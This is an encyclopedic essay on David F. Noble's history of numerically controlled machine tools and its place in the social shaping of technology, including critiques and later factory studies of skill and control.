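# David F. Noble's influence on the study of technology and work

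## What did Noble argue about automated machine tools?

David F. Noble (1945–2010) was an American historian who studied how corporations and the military shape technology. He earned his doctorate under the social critic Christopher Lasch at the University of Rochester and turned his dissertation into *America by Design* (1977), a history of engineers and the rise of the science-based corporation. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he began to study automatically controlled machine tools. He published an essay on them, *Social Choice in Machine Design*, in the journal *Politics and Society* in 1978, and Andrew Zimbalist reprinted it in the collection *Case Studies on the Labor Process* (Noble 1979). His full history of the tools, *Forces of Production*, followed in 1984 and was reissued in 2011. MIT refused him tenure. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial in the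 journal *Technology and Culture*, he later remarked that *America by Design* had got him hired there and *Forces of Production* had got him fired.

In both the essay and the second book, Noble argued against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and then causes social change. He argued that there is always a range of possible designs, that people with power choose among them, and that the machine they choose reflects their interests and beliefs.

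Noble was also entering a debate about the labor process, meaning how employers organize and direct work and who decides how to do it. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) had argued that managers under capitalism steadily move planning and judgment from workers to offices and engineers, leaving workers with simpler tasks and less bargaining power. This is usually called deskilling. Lasch summarized the thesis in *Chip of Fools*, a review of a book about computers, writing that advanced industry rests on "the systematic destruction of skills". Noble agreed that managers wanted this, but he thought Braverman had been too quick to assume that they achieved it.

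### Three ways to cut the same part

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal from a workpiece until it has the right shape, size and finish. Most machine tools are general-purpose and make small batches. This makes them hard to automate, because fixed, single-purpose equipment like that in a car plant is economical only at high volume.

On a conventional machine, the machinist works from a drawing. He sets the speed of the cut and the feed (how fast the tool advances into the metal), moves the tool with cranks and levers, and makes corrections based on what he sees, hears and feels. Managers had already found ways to rely less on his skill. Guides called jigs and holders called fixtures let a less skilled operator run a job that a better-trained worker had set up. From the 1930s, tracer machines copied the outline of a template. Even with these devices, the knowledge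 of how to make the part was still on the shop floor.

In record-playback, the machinist makes the first part by hand while a recorder stores the machine's movements on magnetic tape, which the machine then replays to make the rest. The engineers Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee demonstrated such a system in 1947 at General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York. It could record a machine under manual control or a stylus following a template, and it reproduced the motions to within a thousandth of an inch. Its designers expected users to edit out mistakes and the pauses when the machinist stopped to measure. But every new part needed a new recording, so the shop would still need people who could machine it. Noble called the method a multiplier of skill.

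Numerical control (NC) starts instead from the drawing, so no machinist has to make the part first. A programmer, usually in an office, turns the drawing into a mathematical description of the part, and then into a path for the cutting tool along as many as five axes, or directions of movement. The programmer breaks this path into hundreds or thousands of instructions and codes them on a tape, which the machine's controls convert into electrical signals. In principle, the operator only has to load the metal, press start and remove the finished piece.

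John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, had the idea while using a computer to calculate where to drill holes for blade templates. He sold it to the Air Force in 1949 and subcontracted the research to MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, which demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952.

### The Air Force as customer

Noble gave two explanations for the success of numerical control (NC), one of which concerns relations between firms. In the essay, he wrote that the military spent at least $62 million on the research, development and transfer of NC between 1949 and 1959. The book attributes this figure to an unaudited estimate by Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the commercial NC systems. Noble could not check it against the Air Force's files, some of which had been destroyed before he began his research.

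Spending on research did not create buyers for NC. Up to 1953, only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, was interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955, NC supporters inside the Air Force rewrote a program for stockpiling machine tools to specify NC instead of tracer control. The Air Force ordered 105 machines, 63 new and 42 converted, and put them in its contractors' factories. It paid for purchase, installation and maintenance, and it paid the contractors to learn how to use the machines. Machine-tool builders now had a guaranteed market where performance mattered far more than price. Noble argued that they therefore had no reason to design a cheaper machine for ordinary shops.

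Software developed in the same way. In 1956 Douglas Ross at MIT devised APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a general programming language that could describe cutting in up to five axes. The Air Force liked it because a contractor could move a job to another machine or factory without starting again. The aircraft companies already had their own languages, more than forty by Ross's estimate, which were less flexible but simpler and proven. Their programmers resisted the change, but senior managers overruled them because the companies depended on military contracts that reimbursed their costs and added a fee.

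APT needed a large computer and mathematically trained programmers, and small firms had neither. Noble argued that APT's adoption as the standard delayed simpler languages by a decade. He documents one case in which an aircraft industry committee examined a rival system from the company Alwac in 1958, found that it suited small computers, and drafted a recommendation to fund it. After objections, the committee deleted the company's name and asked only for support of small-computer programs in general, and the Air Force did little in response.

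Ownership of NC machines fits this account. In 1973, shops with fewer than a hundred employees made up 83 percent of the metalworking industry but owned 22 percent of its NC machines.

### Who controls the shop

Noble's other explanation, which made the essay famous, concerns relations between managers and workers. A machinist who sets his own speeds and feeds also decides how much he produces in a day. Machinists used this power to hold output to a level they had agreed on. They did this to protect piece rates, to stretch out work when layoffs threatened, and to keep some time for themselves. Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, called the practice soldiering; by Noble's time it was called pacing. Taylor had tried to end it by writing machinists' knowledge into management's handbooks, with limited success, and Noble saw automation as another attempt to end it.

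The timing partly supports Noble. In January 1946 the electrical workers' union struck General Electric across the country, and machinists led the strike in Schenectady. The company settled in March for a raise of 18½ cents an hour and later conceded that the union had clearly won. Holmes began his automation project the same year, and nobody told the union about it. Parsons kept his project secret from the auto workers' union in his shop. But labor trouble alone cannot explain the preference for NC, because the Schenectady laboratory produced record-playback, the system that kept the machinist in charge.

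Noble relied on what engineers told him to show that managers preferred numerical control (NC) to record-playback. Machine builders and aircraft companies came to see record-playback and were unimpressed. One visitor said he wanted a machine that did what he said and not what he did. Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, recalled that managers liked NC because they could write down what they wanted without having to argue. Earl Troup, whose group at General Electric dealt with industrial applications, explained that NC moved control of the machine from the machinist to management, and added, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" These are frank statements from people who were there, but they are memories, some of them thirty years old, and mostly from the men who designed the equipment. Noble has much less from the customers who decided against buying it.

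His best evidence on this point comes from Ford. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in the company's tool and die shop at Dearborn, spent a few hours teaching two machinists to write simple NC programs with a calculator and a tape punch. He then compared their programs for three typical parts with programs from Ford's computer office. The machinists' versions cost a fifth as much and took a quarter of the time. Machinists in the shop did their own programming for about a year and a half, until the union demanded that the work stay with its members. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to go back to using the computer office's programs. The machines were the same in both cases, so the dispute was about who would program them. This evidence is limited because it rests on Kuhn's account of three parts, and Ford published nothing about it.

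Noble's claim was more careful than the version that often circulates, because he also listed practical reasons for adopting numerical control (NC). NC promised larger savings on jigs, fixtures and templates, it could cut shapes that other methods could not, and the subsidies were enormous. He wrote that he gave most space to control because other accounts usually left it out. He also denied that the desire for control was simply a desire for profit. In his view, engineers and managers distrusted human judgment as such and wanted to remove it even where nobody had shown that doing so would be profitable.

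### "Twice determined"

Noble argued that social relations determine a technology when powerful people design and install it, and again when workers and managers fight over its use. He therefore did not think that exposing the intentions behind these machine tools was enough to show what happened in the factories. Braverman, by contrast, had tended to infer the outcome from the plan when he discussed NC.

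Managers had hoped to set pay rates from the running time of the tape. But tools wear, castings vary and programs contain mistakes, so operators had to keep stepping in, and the running time was a poor guide. NC machines therefore had override dials that let an operator change the programmed feed. Noble found shops where every dial stood at 70 or 80 percent. Operators were still setting their own pace, which some people called the "70 percent syndrome". Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, then found that the shop could not make good parts without the operators' adjustments.

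Deskilling stalled for related reasons. Many firms first put unskilled workers on the new machines, then upgraded the job when they saw that a crash could wreck very expensive equipment. In union shops, the grading of NC work was still openly fought over; a strike closed General Electric's plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, for a month in the winter of 1965. Noble concluded that much of the knowledge needed to make a part had remained on the shop floor. Sociologists later tested that conclusion in other factories.

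Noble compared Lynn with a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, Norway, to show how far the outcome could vary. The two plants had roughly equal workforces, similar products and the same types of computer numerical control (CNC), a later form of NC that lets people edit programs on a computer at the machine. At Lynn the company forbade operators to edit programs and often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when the programmers were at home, the machine could stand idle until morning. Operators at Kongsberg routinely edited programs. They reordered cuts, added and removed operations, and produced a corrected tape, which a programmer approved for the plant's library.

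Noble attributed the difference mainly to the Norwegian metalworkers' union. From 1971, the union hired government computer scientists to study the new systems, and it won agreements that gave it a say in the systems' introduction. Its local branch had a "data shop steward" whose job was to scrutinize every system management proposed.

The comparison is good evidence against determinism, because plants with similar machines had opposite arrangements. It is weaker evidence of what caused the difference, because Noble himself said that Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway, with a strong union in a close-knit town. It is also in tension with the first half of his argument, since if two plants can run the same equipment so differently, the design of the equipment matters less than the story of record-playback suggests. CNC may be a special case, since it brought editing back to the machine,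 which early NC had not done.

In Shorrock and Selvaggio's interview *Automation Madness* (1984), Noble described returning to a Norwegian plant that had impressed him in 1977. He found it full of equipment designed to eliminate workers, and a large layoff followed about a week later. He now judged that the union agreements had been "not effective" and had mostly made it easier to introduce new machinery.

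### Was record-playback a real alternative?

Noble's case depends on record-playback having been a workable alternative. If it could not do the job, its disappearance needs no social explanation. Noble partly conceded this point in the essay, acknowledging that neither record-playback nor a machinist working by hand could cut the complex four- and five-axis parts the Air Force wanted.

Evidence in the book qualifies this concession. In 1951 Lockheed, under an Air Force contract, asked for bids on a five-axis machine to cut aircraft skins. Giddings and Lewis proposed record-playback, with templates instead of a machinist's hands guiding the first cut. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, supported the bid because he thought NC was too expensive and not yet ready. Giddings and Lewis won the contract but switched to computer-prepared tapes before regular production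 began, so nobody found out whether the original proposal would have worked. Only five of the 105 machines in the Air Force's big order had five axes, and the rest had three.

Controlling three axes was also a challenge for record-playback. General Electric had demonstrated its system on a lathe, which moves in two dimensions, and the company's engineers could not convince visitors that the system would control three without losing accuracy. Visitors also disliked its roughly 200 vacuum tubes, and pointed out that it copied any error in the template and then added its own. Holmes thought money would have fixed these faults, and he admitted that the lack of a complete working system had put buyers off.

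The alternative looks stronger for ordinary work. David Gossard, an engineer, revived it in the late 1960s by letting machinists simulate the cutting on a screen. He estimated that 80 percent of NC work outside aerospace needed only contours in a flat plane with a programmed depth, or something simpler. So the case that the alternative could have worked is fairly good for small commercial shops, but poor for the aircraft parts that NC was funded to make.

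Holmes's project had lost its funding by about 1950, two years before MIT had a machine to show, so the first customers to reject record-playback were not comparing it with a working rival. They may have rejected it because it depended on machinists, as the engineers said, or because the prototype they saw was unfinished, and Noble's evidence is consistent with both explanations.

He could point to other attempts, however. The Gisholt company in Wisconsin built a lathe that machinists could program themselves, and Warner and Swasey of Cleveland sold one that recorded an operator's cuts. Both disappeared in the 1960s for local reasons, including a slump, a takeover and a shortage of money. The idea succeeded in robotics. Workers programmed the first industrial robots, which General Motors began buying in 1961, by guiding the arm by hand. This shows that the principle was sound and that a large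 employer would buy a machine programmed on the shop floor when it suited the task, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal by management.

Historians generally received the book well. Carroll Pursell predicted in the *American Historical Review* that it would become a classic, and the journalist James Fallows called it detailed, gripping and convincing. According to *David F. Noble*, the sharpest dissent came from the labor historian David Brody in *Science*. Brody shared Noble's interest in workers' control of the shop floor but thought Noble's dogmatism was a disservice to that cause. He also saw a gap between the military's aims and those of corporate managers. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but complained of "inattention to basic chronology" and that Noble pushed aside economic explanations in favor of social and political ones.

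Noble's text partly answers Brody. He treats officers, managers and engineers as separate groups whose ideas reinforced one another, and he quotes an Air Force general who welcomed APT in 1959 because it would do away with many technicians and machinists. But one general's remark does not show that the Air Force spent the money for that reason. The shapes it needed to cut and its wish to move work between factories were reason enough.

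Noble anticipated objections on economic grounds. He wrote that firms rarely check whether a machine has paid for itself, and that the estimates come from people who want to buy it. In 1975 government accountants similarly found no reliable way to predict the full cost of an NC installation. But the lack of reliable costs also means Noble cannot show that NC was the worse bargain. The closest he comes to a direct comparison is Kuhn's example of three parts at Ford.

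In letters that The New York Review of Books printed in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die systems company in Michigan, raised a different objection. He wrote that small shops had embraced NC because it suited medium-sized batches, and that they had about 90 percent of the machines. Fallows, who by now called the book a mixture of "the masterful and the overstated", answered with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees held 60 percent of NC equipment, the same as their share of all machine tools. Small shops had owned 22 percent of NC equipment ten years earlier and had roughly caught up as its price fell. Kuttner also wrote that he had never seen a shop make the change to NC successfully without an experienced machinist in control of it.

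## How did his case become part of the social shaping of technology?

The doubt about record-playback matters outside the history of machine tools. If engineers could have automated a lathe in only one way, social causes would explain little about the resulting design. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, built a research method on this point in *Marx and the Machine* (1984). He relied on an earlier essay by Noble because *Forces of Production* came out the same year as his own.

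MacKenzie's main subject was Marx, who had a reputation as a technological determinist for his famous line that the hand mill produces feudal society and the steam mill produces capitalism. MacKenzie thought the reputation undeserved. He pointed out that in *Capital*, wage labor comes before machinery. Employers first hired artisans who went on working as before, then gathered them under one roof and divided up their tasks. Skilled workers could still resist their employers, which was part of the reason employers turned to machines. The motive throughout was valorization, Marx's term for increasing the value of capital through production.

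This left open whether social relations affect the design of machines or only how quickly employers adopt them. A Marxist could accept that strikes sped up mechanization and still believe that the machines would have been designed the same way without them. MacKenzie found that Marx had never settled the question, and he turned to historians for an answer.

### From a history to a method

In MacKenzie's method, the historian first looks for contingency, meaning that a workable alternative existed, and then asks why people chose one design over the other. For production technology, MacKenzie thought Marx's theory showed where to look. A machine has to suit the materials it works on, but in a capitalist firm it also has to help make a profit, and that usually involves maintaining certain relations between employer and workers.

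In the first step, MacKenzie identified two ways to automate machine tools, record-playback and numerical control (NC). He judged it "far from clear that only numerical control was a priori viable". In the second step, he identified skilled machinists' ability to set the pace of production or disrupt it as a problem of valorization. He suggested that NC won because it seemed to solve that problem better. This claim is about what managers expected, so it is consistent with Noble's finding that operators often kept control of the pace anyway.

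Both steps are weaker than this summary suggests. The first requires only doubt that NC was the only option, which is not evidence that record-playback would have worked. For the second, MacKenzie quoted a single engineer's recollection that NC moved control to management. Elsewhere in the essay he warned historians not to take inventors' accounts of their own work at face value, and the same caution applies to this recollection. His summary also omits the Air Force's role, which is half of Noble's explanation.

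MacKenzie himself raised one major objection to the method, that historians may miss an alternative that did exist. A design's supporters have an interest in hiding other options, because the easiest way to defend the design is to call it technically necessary. Habit can also stop engineers from imagining alternatives. A historian can therefore show that an alternative existed but can hardly show that none did.

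One remedy is to build the alternative. MacKenzie gave the example of workers at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, who drew up plans to move from military to "socially useful" products and to reverse deskilling. David Gossard's later revival of record-playback is the nearest equivalent for machine tools.

### The anthology

The approach got its name from *The Social Shaping of Technology: How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum* (1985), an anthology that MacKenzie edited with Judy Wajcman, a sociologist then at the University of New South Wales. Pittinsky (2019), in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*, credits them with coining the concept.

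Noble's essay appears in both editions of *The Social Shaping of Technology*, as the tenth piece in 1985 and the fourteenth in 1999, each time in the part on the technology of production. That part opens with the historian Marc Bloch on watermills and feudal authority, followed by Marx on the machine and the worker and Braverman on technology and capitalist control. Noble's essay is one of the detailed histories that apply the theory set out by Marx and Braverman. Cynthia Cockburn's study of typesetting comes directly after it.

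In the 1985 collection, the texts by Braverman and Noble were separated by two studies of the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine. The studies were by Tine Bruland and William Lazonick, whose work MacKenzie had discussed in his essay. Bruland argued that industrial conflict had prompted the machine's development. Lazonick found that it did not bring the discipline its promoters promised, because the male spinners of Lancashire kept their position and built a strong union. He also found that employers preferred mules slightly less automatic than they could have had, so that an inattentive spinner would break several hundred threads at once and lose pay, rather than hide a tangle inside the finished yarn.

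The second edition of *The Social Shaping of Technology* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) dropped both mule studies but kept the pieces by Noble and Cockburn, alongside newer work on subjects such as word-processing software. MacKenzie and Wajcman still presented the pieces on production as showing that workplace relations shape technology. In its description of the book, the publisher asks whether efficiency or social control shapes production technology. Noble had not treated the two as mutually exclusive, since he also listed practical reasons for NC.

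### Bridges and typesetting machines

"Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, comes right after the editors' introduction in both editions. Winner's best-known example is the bridges Robert Moses built over the Long Island parkways. They had as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for buses, which were twelve feet high. Winner argued that Moses wanted to keep poor and Black people, who depended on buses, away from his park at Jones Beach.

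Contingency is much easier to show in Winner's example of the low bridges than in Noble's case, because whoever built them could have built them higher. The motive for building them low is harder to establish. MacKenzie stated it as fact in 1984, but when he reprinted his essay in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), he reworded it as Winner's argument.

Another of Winner's examples is closer to Noble's case. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic molding machines that unskilled workers could run in his Chicago factory. According to Winner, the castings were worse and cost more, and McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had destroyed the molders' union. If this is right, an employer knowingly accepted higher costs and worse castings to gain control over his workers. This is evidence about why McCormick bought the machines, but it does not show that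 anyone designed them for that purpose.

Winner also argued more broadly that some technologies, whatever their detailed design, fit certain political arrangements better than others. He thought that reliance on plutonium, for example, would increase pressure for state surveillance. Noble's comparison of Lynn and Kongsberg suggests that computer-controlled machine tools are not such a technology, since the two factories ran similar equipment under opposite rules.

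Cockburn's case, as MacKenzie summarized it, begins as Marx would have expected. British newspaper and printing employers wanted a machine to replace hand compositors, who were well paid and well organized. Several were available by the end of the nineteenth century. The Hattersley typesetter divided the work into parts, some of which employers could give to cheaper workers. The Linotype kept the work together, and the London Society of Compositors welcomed it because it did not depend on "boy or girl labour". The Linotype won, and the union campaigned successfully to keep women out of the composing room.

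The rival typesetting machines were finished products that employers and compositors could compare. Several firms developed record-playback, but General Electric showed prospective buyers an unfinished prototype. The compositors also influenced which machine prevailed, while the machinists at General Electric did not know about the project. Cockburn argued more broadly that the skilled men were defending their trade against women as well as employers, so a machine can reflect male power along with the power of capital.

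In his essay, Noble describes machinists as workers facing managers but says little about who could become a machinist. According to *David F. Noble*, he began to consider gender at the urging of Sally Hacker, who shared his office at MIT in 1975, and he later wrote *A World Without Women* (1992) about the clerical culture of Western science.

By 1996 MacKenzie was calling both studies "now-classic". He used them to argue that when someone describes a technology as the best, historians should ask whom it is best for.

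### No single dominant force

The second edition opened with a much revised essay on theory, *Introductory essay*, in which MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) wrote that no single force dominates the shaping of a technology in almost all the cases they knew of. Their model case changed from a factory to Paul Ceruzzi's history of personal computing, in which 1960s radicals, hobbyists who wanted a computer to play with, and earlier work on shared mainframes all contributed. IBM, the most powerful company in the business, came to the field late and eventually lost much of its dominance. This history fits poorly with the view that technology reflects the existing distribution of power.

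They also wrote that social causes need not involve class, gender or ethnicity, and used Eda Kranakis's study of two suspension bridges as an example. James Finley, an American, wanted to sell the right to use his patented design, so he chose proportions that made the arithmetic easy for local craftsmen. Claude Navier, a French state engineer, designed his bridge to display the power of mathematics, which his profession rewarded. Both designs had social causes, but neither cause concerned employers and workers.

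Noble's essay contains material for a similar reading of NC. He noted that the MIT team consisted mainly of control engineers and mathematicians, few of whom had any machining experience, and that they expected to reproduce a machinist's skill without much trouble. Graduate students wrote the first programs by hand, which was slow and tedious. Douglas Ross then replaced the separate routines for each shape with one general system, APT. Mathematicians might well have preferred that solution even if no manager had complained about machinists. Noble attributed such preferences to an ideology that engineers shared with managers and officers, whereas Kranakis's approach would start with what earned an engineer credit among his colleagues.

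MacKenzie and Wajcman then criticized their own first edition. They had mostly treated social shaping as the influence of social relations on artifacts, as if the two were separate, and had neglected how artifacts influence social relations. They now held that technology and society make each other. They took this idea partly from Bruno Latour and the primatologist Shirley Strum, who argued that human societies, unlike baboon societies, depend on objects to hold them together over time and distance.

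Noble's phrase "twice determined" has the same limitation, because it treats social relations as the cause both times, first in design and then in use. Yet his evidence shows that machines also changed those relations. Once a shop had NC, its managers and operators argued over tapes, override dials and locked cabinets, and programmers became a third party to the dispute.

### Did NC win because it was first to get orders?

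One idea in the 1999 essay offers a rival explanation of NC's success. The economist Brian Arthur had argued that many technologies improve as more people adopt them, since users gain experience and engineers concentrate on fixing weak points. A design that gets ahead early, for whatever reason, can build a lead that its rivals never overcome. Economists call this path dependence. MacKenzie had written in *Knowing Machines* that, as a result, technologies "may be best because they have triumphed".

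The early history of NC fits this pattern well. When the Air Force rewrote its stockpiling program in 1955, the only complete NC machine was the one at MIT. According to Noble, machine-tool builders increased their research and development spending eightfold between 1951 and 1957, although the Air Force's order cannot explain the growth that came before it. Control manufacturers then wrote programs called postprocessors to make their equipment work with APT, which gave them a stake in the standard. Record-playback had no comparable help. A factory owner choosing between the two in the 1960s could therefore have had good reason to buy NC without caring who controlled the shop floor.

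Path dependence does not explain why the Air Force placed the order, so Noble's account of military funding and of what the Air Force wanted to cut is still needed. But the theory removes the need to assume that managers continued to prefer control over machinists. It also supports Noble on an important point, because if NC improved by being adopted, its later superiority is not evidence that record-playback was a dead end. Noble made a similar argument in *Forces of Production*, writing that technologies have rarely faced anything like a disciplined natural selection.

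The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have challenged the general theory. They argue that a clearly better rival is seldom shut out for long, because its maker can sell below cost to create a market or a government can subsidize it. On this view, the disappearance of the Gisholt and Warner and Swasey lathes in the 1960s counts against record-playback. MacKenzie and Wajcman answered that people often do not know how good an undeveloped alternative could become, so it is safer to improve what they already have. A company looking at General Electric's prototype was in much the same position.

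### Whose opinion of the machine counts?

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed the social construction of technology, an approach that starts from the groups involved with an artifact, which they call the relevant social groups. Different groups can understand the same machine differently and can even disagree about whether it works, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretative flexibility. They therefore argue that a machine works because the relevant groups have accepted it, so the fact that it works can't explain its success.

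The groups involved with numerical control (NC) also wanted different things from it. The Air Force wanted five-axis cutting, for example, while small shops needed something affordable. Researchers using this approach can study such disagreements without assuming that the one between managers and workers matters most.

MacKenzie and Wajcman agreed that historians should explain why a machine works, but thought Bijker and Pinch gave too little weight to the material world. For the same reason, they preferred the word "shaping" to "construction", which can suggest that nothing solid is there. Bruni (2003), reviewing *The Social Shaping of Technology (2nd ed.)*, considered this compatibility with realism an important feature of the book. The point matters for record-playback because its accuracy in three axes depended on circuits and metal as well as on people's opinions.

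Noble's side can use MacKenzie and Wajcman's other criticism as a reply. Bijker had suggested finding the relevant groups by noting everyone whom the historical documents mention in connection with an artifact. MacKenzie and Wajcman objected that some people have so little access to the design of a technology that its records don't mention them. They named women, ethnic minorities and manual workers as likely examples, and warned against concluding from their absence that class or gender had no effect.

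General Electric and John Parsons both kept their projects from the unions. A historian who counted only participants in the design work would therefore find engineers, officers and executives but no machinists, and might conclude that labor relations had nothing to do with it. Noble found the machinists because he asked the engineers about them. But an irrelevant group would be missing from the records too, so historians still need positive evidence that an absent group had an effect. MacKenzie and Wajcman admitted that they had no formula for finding it.

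Brian Martin, reviewing *Knowing Machines*, noticed a similar gap in MacKenzie's own work. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had interviewed dozens of nuclear weapons experts about whether the world could lose the knowledge of how to build the bomb, but had apparently consulted nobody in the peace movement, which Martin thought was an obvious relevant group. Martin also thought MacKenzie's interests had shifted since 1984 from Marx toward mainstream economics. He defended Noble against MacKenzie's later objection that control cannot be capital's final goal.

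### His place in the field

Scholars in the field kept using Noble's case even as they gave up the model that MacKenzie had built on it. Noble's essay appeared again in 1991 in a collection on technology in education. In a survey of the philosophy of technology, Brey (1997) cited *Forces of Production*, the anthology, and Pinch and Bijker as work that had challenged technological determinism on empirical grounds. The three works disagree about what shapes technology, but all could be used as evidence that it does not develop by its own logic.

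The memorial *David F. Noble* credits the essay with connecting research on the labor process to the new social-construction camp, and calls it still "something of a staple" in 2011. It also traces Noble's influence in efforts to give citizens a say in technology, such as the work of the Loka Institute. The memorial is a sympathetic source, since its author had taken Noble's evening seminar at MIT and owed his place in graduate school partly to a letter from him.

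According to the same memorial, Merritt Roe Smith wrote in his review of *Forces of Production* that the subject was so new that there was no comparable scholarship to judge the book against. The memorial's author thought this might still be true in 2011. By then the case had been in anthologies for three decades, and its account of how NC came to be designed still rested largely on one historian's research.

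## What did studies of factory work find when they tested his account?

Noble claimed that managers chose numerical control (NC) partly because they expected it to give them control of the shop floor. Other writers have often merged this claim with two others, that NC did give managers control and that it deskilled machinists. Noble reported that managers had mostly been disappointed on both points, and he criticized Braverman for deducing results from intentions. But skill is easier to observe than motive, and much of the later research was about deskilling.

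Noble's readers also conflated the claims. Nancy Holmstrom (1988), in *Their Technology -- and Ours*, used his essay to argue that numerical control, as companies had deployed it, deskilled machinists by separating programming from running the machine. She noted with satisfaction that managers' control was still incomplete, because the machines needed intelligent and willing workers. James Fallows thought Noble had implied that automation "almost inevitably" deskills people, although Noble meant his comparison of Lynn and Kongsberg as evidence against that view.

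### Did machinists lose skill?

Whether NC reduced the skill that work required depends partly on which workers one counts. Peter Downs (1981), in *Technology and Productivity*, described the machine shops of St. Louis, where he worked as a machinist. NC machines needed so many manual corrections that companies trained only very skilled operators to run them. Setup workers perhaps needed less skill than before. Tool and die makers clearly needed less, because NC required simpler jigs and fixtures. At McDonnell Douglas, NC milling started from a precision casting instead of a metal slab, and Downs wondered whether the foundry workers now needed more skill.

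Downs relied mostly on his own experience and on conversations with other machinists, and he was not entirely consistent. When he discussed strikes, he wrote that a company could train replacement operators in a few days. Both statements could be true if almost anyone can run a working tape but dealing with a faulty one takes a good machinist.

Maryellen Kelley (1986), a management scholar at the University of Massachusetts, compared case studies, including some of her own, of how managers in several countries designed jobs around programmable automation. The term covers NC, computer numerical control (CNC) and linked systems of such machines. She found no overriding pattern of deskilling and little evidence of a general rise in skill. She attributed the differences between cases to the form of the technology, the industrial relations system, unexpected technical problems, and how each plant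 had previously organized work.

Kelley also distinguished three management policies: scientific management, technocentric participative and worker-centered participative. The Lynn plant Noble described looks like scientific management, and Kongsberg looks worker-centered. Her review therefore supports his view that the equipment does not determine the outcome, and it is evidence against Braverman's thesis as a general rule. But case studies cannot show how common each policy was.

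By the end of the decade there was enough research for *Automation and Skill* (Adler and Borys, 1989) to cover "three generations" of it. The paper appeared in *Politics and Society*, which had also published Noble's essay. *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (Adler, 1990) then described two kinds of objection to Braverman. Some critics accepted that capitalism tends to deskill workers but thought markets, ideology or the local balance of power could weaken the tendency. Others denied there was any single trend, because employers can design jobs in several ways.

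Adler argued that the long-term trend under capitalism may be toward more skill, with deskilling a short-lived, local exception. He thought Marx could be read this way too, since Marx wrote that modern industry needs workers fit for varied tasks and pointed to the growth of technical schools. Adler's argument concerns workers in general over many decades, so it could be true even if NC had deskilled every machinist in a particular plant. He claimed only that the available data made this trend plausible enough to discuss.

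### Who controlled the programs?

Whoever can write or change an NC program has much of the control that managers and machinists were fighting over.

Early studies found that managers gained control. Noble cited the sociologist Earl Lundgren, who surveyed large metalworking shops in the late 1960s and found a dramatic transfer of planning and control from the shop floor to the office. In Britain, Erik Christiansen found in 1968 that machinists kept their old pay scale and control of the whole machining process only where the machines had record-playback or plugboard controls. His finding is some of the best support for Noble's view that the design of the machines itself mattered, because it compares different designs in use. But Christiansen found only six record-playback machines, all of them jig borers, which make precisely placed holes.

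The 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books was partly about whether large shops like Lundgren's were typical. B. Kuttner, the tool and die systems maker, agreed that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but thought they were exceptions. He believed most NC machines were in small job shops. There, he wrote, the same machinist now both planned and made the cut, which was "the opposite of deskilling".

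The 1983 survey that Fallows cited in reply contradicted Kuttner's claim about where most of the machines were, but not his description of how people worked with them. As Fallows pointed out, a large General Motors plant may contain several small job shops, and the survey did not record who wrote the programs. Fallows accepted that Kuttner's description might become more representative as NC spread to smaller shops. Downs had written only three years earlier that small shops generally could not afford NC.

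In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley (1989) studied American plants of various sizes that used machines with microprocessors. She tested two predictions. Labor-process writers expected strict Taylorism, in which office staff plan the work and shop-floor workers follow orders, while "post-Taylorist" writers saw a chance for workers to take control of the machines. Neither prediction fit the plants well, because white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control.

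Kelley's result does not necessarily contradict Lundgren's, because Lundgren surveyed shops before CNC made it much easier to edit a program at the machine. If control did move back toward the shop floor after the equipment changed, the design made some difference, as Noble had argued. But managers at Lynn had locked the controls of their CNC machines, so the new equipment did not by itself give workers control.

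Downs described another way for employers to gain power, which does not depend on anyone's skill. Wagner Electric removed conventional machines in St. Louis and installed NC machines in a "right to work" state, where unions are weaker because they cannot require the workers they represent to pay dues. Emerson Electric installed NC machines in its St. Louis plant. Hundreds of people lost their jobs, and both companies sent more work to small and medium-sized shops, which were generally not unionized.

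Parts Fabricators, a shop with about 70 workers, paid most of them between $4.00 and $4.75 an hour. In 1978 it employed more than 360 people to fill 60 jobs. Anyone who studied only the remaining NC operators at Emerson would have missed these workers, although Downs thought NC had made their position worse too.

### Why did companies buy the machines?

Alan Lewis made the most direct test of the claim about motives in *Technology and Management*, a doctoral thesis at McGill University. He interviewed production managers at 60 engineering and metalworking firms in Quebec and Ontario and asked why their firms had bought each machine. He chose firms of different sizes and from different branches of the industry.

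The managers overwhelmingly gave technical reasons. They needed precise tolerances, had complicated shapes to cut, or worked with materials that were hard to machine. They hardly ever mentioned the cost or resistance of skilled workers. Lewis found no clear trend toward deskilling, and the skills in short supply, such as welding, toolmaking and conventional machining, were the same as a decade before. Disputes with unions over NC were rare, and most concerned older workers' right to stay on conventional machines. He concluded that the class conflict Noble described in the United States had no counterpart in these firms.

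His findings count heavily against the view that managers everywhere bought NC to control machinists, but less against Noble's account of its design. By the 1970s record-playback had largely disappeared, so a manager buying a machine was usually choosing between NC and conventional equipment. That manager could have preferred NC for purely technical reasons even if earlier customers had rejected record-playback because it depended on machinists.

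Lewis also relied on what managers told him, and Noble had reason to distrust such answers. In a Connecticut plant, Noble asked two managers why operators could not write the simpler programs. They said operators did not know how to set feeds and speeds, and he replied that the same people did so on conventional machines. They said operators could not understand the programming language, and he replied that operators could often read the coded tape. Finally one manager admitted, "We don't want them to."

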